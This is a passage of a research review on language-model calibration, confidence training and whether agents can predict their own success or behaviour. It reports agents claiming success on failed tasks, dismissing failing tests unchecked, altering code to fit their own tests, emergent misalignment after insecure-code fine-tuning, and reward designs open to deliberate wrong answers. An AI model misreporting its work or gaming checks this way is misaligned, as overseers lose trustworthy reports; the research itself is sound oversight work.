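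- **The new questions differ from the calibration set.** Guo and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution. A single temperature also can't fix a model that is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about arithmetic.

### What post-training does to calibration

According to Mattei and Loureiro's review, language models are fairly well calibrated after the first stage of training, but reinforcement learning and written reasoning tend to undo this. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning models usually get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

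Two recent studies measured stated confidence before and after this kind of training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The table gives ECE.

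| | Before | After right-or-wrong training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, eight general datasets | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Calibration improved on the kind of question used in training, mainly because accuracy rose, but got worse elsewhere. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 40% to 63%, while its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50. Its ECE after training was 0.37, which is what a model with 63% accuracy would get by stating 100% confidence every time. On the other datasets, its accuracy barely changed, so its higher confidence made its calibration worse.

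Training may not improve a model's calibration even on the subject it was trained on. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with its reasoning mode off and tested it on a 2024 competition. The paper reports that average confidence rose during training and that its measure of calibration error increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

A right-or-wrong reward raises confidence in two ways. It does not depend on stated confidence, so a model gets no extra penalty for writing "100%" beside a wrong answer. It also favours guessing over abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues argue.

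Second, training rewards the model for always giving its most probable answer, which raises token probability and output consistency. Suppose that on a certain type of question the most probable answer is right 60% of the time and the second most probable is right 40% of the time. A model that gives them in those proportions is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while one that always gives the most probable answer is right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes that answer's probability towards 1, although its chance of being right is still 0.6.

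The effect differs before and after the model reasons. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it started reasoning, but that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well once it had finished. The training may also leave useful signals inside the model. For arithmetic, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that right-or-wrong training changes the output probabilities but not the internal representation of errors. Damani and colleagues' results on mathematics partly fit this. After right-or-wrong training, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47, but a simple probe on the last layer reached 0.65.

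### Fine-tuning on the model's own record

A developer can fine-tune a model on examples of its own answers, each labelled with the confidence it should have stated. Wang and colleagues' version, CalibSFT, has five steps.

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program marks the answers.
2. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and its own result (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for the right responses and 0.3 for the wrong ones. The average target is still 0.6, the model's real success rate.
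3. The target replaces whatever confidence the model stated.
4. The developer picks equal numbers of responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
5. The model trains on the confidence figure in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only in the right ones, so that it doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

After training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B's ECE in that subject fell from 0.34 to 0.14 and its AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.80, with about the same accuracy. On the general datasets, ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had become less confident overall on these datasets, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well, a decline that ECE alone does not show.

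### Reinforcement learning with a scoring rule

Damani and colleagues add a Brier penalty to the usual reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence c. With o = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = o − (c − o)²

The reward is close to 1 for a confident right answer and close to −1 for a confident wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². The model maximizes this by stating c = p, which makes the expected reward p². That is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the calibration term gives the model no reason to sacrifice accuracy.

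Other reward combinations can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the Brier penalty were the whole reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. The log score has this problem even when combined with a reward for being right. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues show that a suitable reward can be built from any bounded proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score.

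They trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that low confidence was appropriate for some questions. In the table, the separate checker is a second copy of the base model, trained to predict whether the first copy's answers are right.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
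|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate checker | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, and it did better than the checker without needing a second model. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. Requiring that analysis from the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

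An ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets is still large, and Damani and colleagues note that the model can give high confidence to several contradictory answers. Whether such training lowers accuracy seems to depend on the set-up. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing calibration methods lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy, but when Wang and colleagues tested the same model, RLCR gave slightly higher accuracy on mathematics than right-or-wrong training (65.3% against 64.2%). *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to limit the loss of accuracy by also using the confidence a model states about its reasoning.

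Wang and colleagues found another obstacle in how rarely models state low confidence. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes, and it reinforces each confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it, so a rare value gets very little training even if it is the right one. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

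Wang and colleagues report that ECE fell during RLCR training while AUROC did not rise. But the finished model had a higher AUROC than the original on mathematics (0.82 against 0.72), so the training must have improved discrimination at some point. Fine-tuning with CalibSFT first, to make the model use the whole range of confidence, raised AUROC further to 0.86 and cut ECE from 0.14 to 0.09. On the general datasets, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18 and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71. Adding CalibSFT improved both measures for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried.

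### Putting a risk level in the reward

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold t in each question. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model to obey this threshold, which they call behavioural calibration. They gave Qwen3-4B mathematics problems with a random t between 0 and 1 in the prompt and used Kalai and colleagues' scoring as the reward, so a wrong answer lost t / (1 − t) points.

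This didn't work. The model's rate of refusal hardly depended on t and was too high even at t = 0, where wrong answers lose no points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalty probably contributes too. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 but 99 points at t = 0.99, so a few questions with high thresholds can outweigh all the others.

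Their second method takes t out of the prompt. The model always answers and states a confidence c, and software withholds the answer if c is below t. The reward is the average result over all thresholds, on a rescaled version of the points:

1. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1, and withholding the answer earns 2t − 1.
2. The software releases the answer for every t up to c. This contributes c to the average if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong.
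3. It withholds the answer for every t above c, which contributes c − c² in both cases.
4. The total is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

This is exactly the RLCR reward, o − (c − o)². Maximising it trains the model for a user whose tolerance for errors is not known in advance, and that user can choose t later without retraining the model.

Wu and colleagues tested the result on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and compared it with GPT-5, a leading model at the time. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

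| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Reward averaged over thresholds | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

A small model can therefore learn to sort its own right and wrong answers better than a much more capable one does. Wu and colleagues also call calibration a transferable "meta-skill", because the model improved on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, after training only on mathematics. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, but its calibration error was still 0.46. Since it got only 5.8% of the questions right, it must have been stating around 50% confidence on average. A model that stated 6% every time would have had almost no calibration error. Wu and colleagues describe the model's calibration error as on a par with that of Gemini 2.5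 Pro, which was 0.45.

### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

The studies so far show that training improves confidence, mostly on familiar kinds of question. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them, in order to investigate what models learn from such training.

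The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and some came in both four-option and ten-option versions. Some topics appeared only in the test. The medical training data, for example, contained no questions about ophthalmology, physiology or skin.

Multiple-choice questions allow accuracy and output consistency to be calculated exactly. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of the option probabilities to its maximum possible value. The two can differ widely. If a model gives 0.94 to a wrong option and 0.02 to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.02 and its output consistency is 0.79.

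Yax and colleagues added a small set of adjustable weights to each model and a probe at its last layer, and trained both to predict the original model's accuracy. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the held-out topics (0.04). After training, the probe's output had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, and the correlation improved for every model and every dataset.

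Part of that rise may come from the change in method, because the first figure is for confidence written as text and the second is for a number read from activations. A probe trained on the unmodified models would have shown how much the extra weights contributed.

The results for Qwen3.5-9B show two different patterns:

| Trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with output consistency |
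|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

In arithmetic, the trained confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly. In medicine, it followed consistency more closely than accuracy, although the training had rewarded only accuracy. The difference was clearest on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Its accuracy on these was close to zero, but the trained confidence was often high and never fell below 25%, the level of a random guess. Most of the ten models behaved this way on the medical and academic questions.

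Yax and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how similar the test questions are to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic topic was easy multiplication, and the training data included easy addition and harder multiplication. Ophthalmology has no such close neighbours. Three further results support this explanation:

- **Changing the subject.** Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but switched to consistency on medical and academic questions. Models trained on those subjects followed consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic.
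- **Measuring the distance.** The further a question was from its 100 nearest training questions in meaning, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).
- **Watching the training.** On medical and academic questions, the models learned to follow consistency first. Later they learned their accuracy on the training questions themselves, but this did not carry over to new topics.

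A probe at the last layer might only be reading consistency from the numbers that are about to become the output. To check this, Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with the probe in the middle of the network. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy fell to 0.55. In arithmetic, confidence now followed accuracy barely more than consistency, but on the other subjects it still followed consistency. The information about consistency is therefore present well before the output.

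The models mostly had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had compressed them to 4 bits per weight to fit them on one graphics processor. The models answered only multiple-choice questions, without writing out any reasoning. Results might differ for larger models, open-ended questions or confidence stated in words.

### How much a trained model knows about its own knowledge

Yax and colleagues propose that a model has learned two things. One is its track record, such as "I usually get easy multiplication right", which an outside observer could also compile from the same results. The other is how to judge how settled its own answer is. This judgment works on any subject, but a false belief can be just as settled as a true one. In the Brazil example, this kind of training would probably also give high confidence to a model that answers "Rio de Janeiro" ten times out of ten when asked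 for the country's first capital.

Park and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained models on their own test, in which a model answers a trivia question and separately says whether it knows the answer. They made random changes to the weights, scored each altered copy, and moved the model's weights towards those of the best-scoring copies. A model got 2 points for a right answer with "yes", 0 for a wrong answer with "yes", and 1 for any answer with "no", so it could not gain by answering wrongly on purpose. Before training, five small models scored between 0.04 and 0.64 on the signal-detection measure, where 0 is chance. After training, they scored between 0.89 and 1.02, about as high as the best of three commercial models.

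They also checked whether the models were just recognising familiar topics. A model first learned invented facts and then received the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. It became better at judging which invented facts it knew, although the self-knowledge training had not included them. The improvement also appeared in other languages and on other datasets.

This is good evidence that the models don't rely only on cues in the question, but it doesn't show whether they can detect confident errors. A model tends to answer more consistently about invented facts it has learned than about ones it hasn't, so a model that monitored only the consistency of its answers would also pass this test.

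For new subjects, the present evidence therefore supports the claim that training has taught the model to report how settled its answer is, but not the broader claim that it has taught the model "to know what it knows". These reports are still useful because they take one pass through the model instead of ten samples, and settled answers are usually right on subjects the model knows well. They are least useful for the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent.

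A developer can test the broader claim by using questions from subjects that were absent from the confidence training and calculating AUROC separately for wrong answers that the model repeats every time. Comparing the trained confidence with output consistency on the same questions would then show whether the model has learned anything that repeated sampling could not have revealed. If it hasn't, a second model or an outside source is a better way to catch those repeated errors than more training of the same kind.

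## Monitoring progress and success on long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Judging whether a long task will succeed differs from judging a single answer because an early mistake can spoil later steps, although the tools' results may expose it. This judgment can also come before, during or after the work.

### How errors build up

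If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability 0.98 and any failed step makes the task fail, a 50-step task succeeds with probability 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36.

This changes a great deal if the agent can repair its mistakes. Suppose each step breaks a working project with probability f and repairs a broken one with probability g. The chance that the project works after n steps is

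g / (f + g) + f / (f + g) × (1 − f − g)<sup>n</sup>

With f = 0.02 and no repairs, the success rate after 50 steps is again 0.36. With g = 0.1, it is 0.83. An agent must detect a mistake before repairing it, so better self-monitoring can raise the success rate itself.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* with 280 chains of 20 coding requests, built from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agent started each request from the code it had left after the previous one, and hidden tests checked the result without giving the agent any feedback. On average, ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. The simple model predicts that they would finish 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 36% of chains. They finished 39% without an error, and 51% ended with working code because the agents had repaired some of their errors.

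However, agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed, depending on the model. The steps were also not independent, since requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often. This is partly because hard requests tend to come together, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the developers' correct code.

*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend one software feature over several stages, gives a likely reason for the lack of repairs. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

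### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether agents can predict their own success. They took 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software changes that affect about four files each. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. Another agent running the same model then estimated the probability of success in one of four ways:

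- Before the work, it read the task description and the existing code.
- During the work, it read the record of the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it read the finished patch and the changed code.
- In a fault-finding review, it read the same material as after the work, but the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

The estimating agents could read files but not run tests. The table gives their average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

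| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of steps | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% of steps | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Fault-finding review | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

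All three models overestimated their success, except Claude at the 75% mark. The estimates also did little to separate successes from failures. For every model, estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than those made after it, although the later ones were based on more information. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, this difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task on a web browser's dark mode, the agent estimated 45% before the work because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a setting. After reading the patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

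Confidence usually fell as the work went on, but it fell by about the same amount in successful and failed attempts. A drop in confidence was therefore not a good reason to stop an attempt.

The fault-finding review reduced overconfidence but cost about twice as much ($0.52 per task instead of $0.23). For GPT, it lowered the estimates almost equally for successes and failures, so it added no useful information. Correcting the ordinary estimates with Platt scaling gave a lower calibration error (0.01 instead of 0.30), but nearly all the corrected estimates would be close to 35% because the AUROC was only 0.58. For Claude, the review lowered estimates by 0.16 for failures and 0.08 for successes, which would be a real improvement if the difference holds in a larger sample.

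Someone who knew only the agent's actual success rate, and always gave it as the forecast, would have had a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The agents' own estimates before and after the work, including the fault-finding review, scored worse, with bests of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 respectively.

### Newer models

The models in that experiment date from late 2025. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as reviewers of finished code. Each model judged 2,180 implementations. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct one by the same author model for the same request. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the three OpenAI models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. This test is harder than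 the one with SWE-bench Pro because recognising which requests are difficult doesn't help a reviewer.

For some models, reports that agents make just after doing the work are more informative. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models 69 software projects of 5 to 15 steps each, with a limit of two to four hours per step. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problems. The table shows how much less likely failure was when an agent made such a report.

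| Model | Failure rate, all steps | Failure rate after a report of completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

Lack of time explains few of these failures, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) asked eight models to judge their progress in tasks that involve acting in an environment. The models were generally overconfident, but their confidence still separated right judgements from wrong ones better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.93. The models were worse at judging what had just changed than how far the task had progressed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents' confidence can help rank cases but needs correction before it can be read as a probability.

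### Why agents report success when they have failed

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program businesses use to manage orders, stock and staff. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and ran scripts to carry out 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. In one, the agent had to fill two orders for office chairs within a deadline and a budget while keeping a profit margin of at least 25%. A separate program compared the company's database with the correct result. The agents did well on simple scenarios and worse as the number of constraints grew, but they almost always reported success.

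Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to uneven feedback. If a script uses the wrong field name, the software returns an error, and the agent can fix it. If the script contains a bad business decision, it usually runs without an error. For example, one policy allowed purchases only from American suppliers. The agent searched the suppliers' names for words such as "American" and "Northern" instead of checking each supplier's country. The code ran but did not enforce the policy.

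The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. A test would need to run the same scenarios with and without a warning when the agent breaks a business rule. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) offers some indirect support from simulated customer service. Agents claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The telecom tasks may differ in other ways, and Advani notes that more settings of this kind are needed to establish the cause.

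Writing tests gives an agent more feedback, but an agent that misunderstands the task can build the same mistake into its tests. In *FeatureArc*, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's last tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Zeng and colleagues describe an agent that violated the published standard for an email command by reversing two arguments to match a test it had written.

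### Predicting success from activations

A probe can estimate an agent's success without asking it anything. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, compared four such estimates on tasks of up to ten turns involving Linux commands, database queries and short Python programs. They used three small models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each method was trained on four-fifths of the tasks and predicted success on the rest. The table shows AUROC averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type.

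| Method | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated token probability | Average probability of the tokens the agent wrote | 0.55 |
| Holistic trajectory calibration | 48 measures based on token probabilities across the steps | 0.70 |
| Latent trajectory dynamics | 28 measures of how activations change during the task | 0.70 |
| Action representation probe | Last-layer activations at the end of each action, averaged over the task | 0.76 |

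The action probe had the highest AUROC in eight of the nine combinations, so activations seem to contain information about success that token probabilities lack. On average, the other activation method did no better than the stronger method based on token probabilities.

Mammen and colleagues did not compare the probe with stated confidence or with a predictor that sees only the task. The probe may therefore be detecting which tasks are difficult instead of whether a particular attempt is going well. It requires very little computation and could run while an agent works, but it averages activations over all the actions in an attempt, so its accuracy partway through a task would need a separate test.

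### Predicting success from task difficulty

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict success without using the attempt at all. They borrow a formula from the analysis of school exams, which combines an agent's ability θ with a task's difficulty β:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

An agent with an ability of 1 has a 62% chance of success on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. The researchers estimate ability and difficulty from past results. For a new task, they predict the difficulty from its description, the existing code, the tests and a reference solution.

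On new SWE-bench Pro tasks, this gave an AUROC of 0.76. The task description alone gave about 0.72, and each agent's past success rate alone gave 0.66. These figures combine many agents, so they partly reflect the ability to tell strong agents from weak ones. They aren't directly comparable with the AUROCs for a single agent's estimates, where predicting the same success rate for every task scores 0.5.

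In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks, scoring each estimate against the final result. Training raised AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward. But there was no clear improvement when Hathidara compared only successful and failed attempts at the same task. The model had mainly learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. In a text adventure game, training did help the model tell successful attempts from failed ones in the first few steps.

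The step number can also make confidence look more informative than it is. In recorded runs from three environments, a predictor using only the step number and output length had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, while the trained confidence had 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. One likely reason is that failed attempts often run longer, so late steps belong mostly to failures.

### A procedure for checking an agent

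These results suggest asking for an estimate at fixed points, such as before the work, at set fractions of the step limit, and at the end. Engineers should calibrate the estimates from each point separately. In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, Claude's estimates for the same set of attempts averaged 17% at the 75% mark and 61% after the work.

Each progress report should come with evidence that a script or a person can check. If a coding assistant reports that two of four failing tests now pass, it should include the command it ran and the output, which a script can compare with the log. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar recommendation to link status reports to records of commands, file changes and checks of the system's state. Agents should also give evidence when they dismiss a failure. In *FeatureArc*, agents dismissed 321 failing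 tests as unrelated or older problems, but they had first run the same test on the starting code in only 23 cases.

The agent's confidence estimates have to predict success better than a predictor based on task difficulty and the agent's past success rate. To test this, an engineer can run each task several times and compare the agent's confidence at the same step of each attempt. If confidence is no higher in successful attempts than in failed ones, the estimates are useful only for deciding which tasks to assign to a person.

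Finally, someone other than the agent should supply the tests and run them before the agent builds on the result. When Cuadron and Gupta sent agents a message after each failed request, saying only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. In a separate experiment with two models, telling the agent once which tests had failed worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. Occasional false alarms did little harm, since wrongly rejecting one in ten correct results lowered completion by at most two percentage points.

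When work has no tests, as in open-ended data analysis, repeating the analysis is a better check than asking an agent how confident it is in the conclusion. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent's confidence had a correlation of only 0.34 with how results varied across repeated runs. When the data contained no real pattern, the correlation fell to 0.18.

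## Asking a model what it would do

A model's predictions of its own behavior are most useful for situations that are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test directly, but nobody can check those predictions. Researchers therefore test a model's predictions in situations they can set up, by comparing what the model said it would do with what it then does.

### Why an accurate prediction may not be about the model

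Suppose a team runs a coding assistant many times in each of four situations and measures how often it stops to ask a person. In separate conversations, the team asks the assistant to predict each rate. The team also measures the same rates for several other assistants. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | How often the assistant stops | Its own prediction | Average of the other assistants |
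|---|---|---|---|
| A test needs a password | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| The fix requires deleting a file outside the project | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| The request is ambiguous | 30% | 70% | 20% |
| A test runs slowly | 5% | 20% | 10% |

The assistant's predictions have a correlation of 0.92 with its measured rates, but this doesn't show self-knowledge. The average for the other assistants has a correlation of 0.98, and the team can calculate it without asking this assistant anything. For example, most assistants stop when a password is missing, and a model could have learned this from text about AI. To show self-knowledge, a model has to predict its own behavior better than a predictor that has the same information but no access to that model.

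Correlation also doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. On average, the assistant predicts that it will stop 24 percentage points more often than it does, which matters to a team that is about to leave it unsupervised.

### Predicting a single answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues reported the best-known positive result in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about short answers to single prompts:

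1. The model answers a prompt, such as the beginning of a sentence from Wikipedia.
2. In a separate conversation, a question describes the same prompt as a hypothetical and asks for a property of the answer, such as its second character. Asking for the answer itself would be too easy, because the model could ignore the word "suppose" and just respond to the prompt.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on 30,000 of these questions, with the correct properties as the target answers.
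4. They test it on six datasets that were not in the training, without letting it write out any reasoning.

Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always gave the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test whether the models had only learned patterns in the record of their behaviour, the researchers trained a second model on the same record.

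| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

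In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of what it would say matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. This suggests that it was not just reciting a memorised record of its behaviour.

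Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with its earlier layers working out how the answer would begin and its later layers extracting the second character. This would explain why the method fails for long answers, which a model can't work out in a single step. The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the length of a response, the main character of a story they would write, or whether a film review they would write was positive. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether a user's hints would sway them.

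### Naming a tendency learned in training

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues studied broader tendencies. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. A model trained on code with security flaws could output "The code I write is insecure", an example that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites.

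Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. One task was a game in which the model tries to make a person say a secret word without saying it first.

| Trained behaviour | Example of a question | Answers that reflected the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
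| Writing insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | The same, with another list | 68% |

A single vector, added to the model's activations at one layer in place of the fine-tuning, worked about as well, at 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%. But the vector for risky choices produced the right description of insecure code only 18% to 22% of the time, and the vectors for insecure code did no better on questions about risk. The models therefore seem to have learned a separate self-description for each task, not a general ability to observe their own behaviour.

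Some of the answers may also have a simpler explanation. If the vector pushes the model towards anything associated with risk, the model will choose risky gambles and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. That answer would be correct even if the model had no information about its own choices.

Training can also improve such reports. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) found that training made models more accurate at reporting how much weight they give each feature of a choice, including in decisions they had not learned through fine-tuning.

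### Self-ratings after harmful training and its reversal

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models report this change. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code, then tried to reverse the effect by fine-tuning the same models on correct answers or secure code.

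At each stage, a judge model scored the harmfulness of the models' responses to 320 provocative prompts. The models also rated themselves in four formats, such as choosing between "harmless" and "harmful" or giving a number. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the original models scored close to 0. The table gives averages over the three model sizes.

| Most recent training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
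|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 model versions, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. The absolute levels of the two scores are not directly comparable, because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten responses to each prompt.

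The self-ratings were least reliable for the models that stayed harmful after the corrective training on trivia, which is where a safety team would most need them. The largest model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18 after this training, but that of the two smaller models fell only from 0.67 to about 0.56 on average. The smaller models' self-ratings still averaged at most about 0.21, so a team that relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the correction had worked.

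The trivia results have another possible explanation. A model trained to give wrong answers may also give a wrong answer to "Are you harmless or harmful?" If it would originally have said "harmless", the wrong answer is "harmful", and training on correct answers would change it back to "harmless". Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that models may simply have learned to describe themselves as misaligned. Asking the same models whether some other assistant is harmful would help separate these explanations, since a model that gives wrong answers to everything would call that assistant harmful too.

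### Predicting behaviour across many situations

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran the largest test of whether ordinary models can predict their own tendencies. They used nine evaluations, which measure:

- demographic bias in decisions about loans, jobs and parole
- correct answers to exam questions
- giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees
- choosing a wrong answer that earns more points
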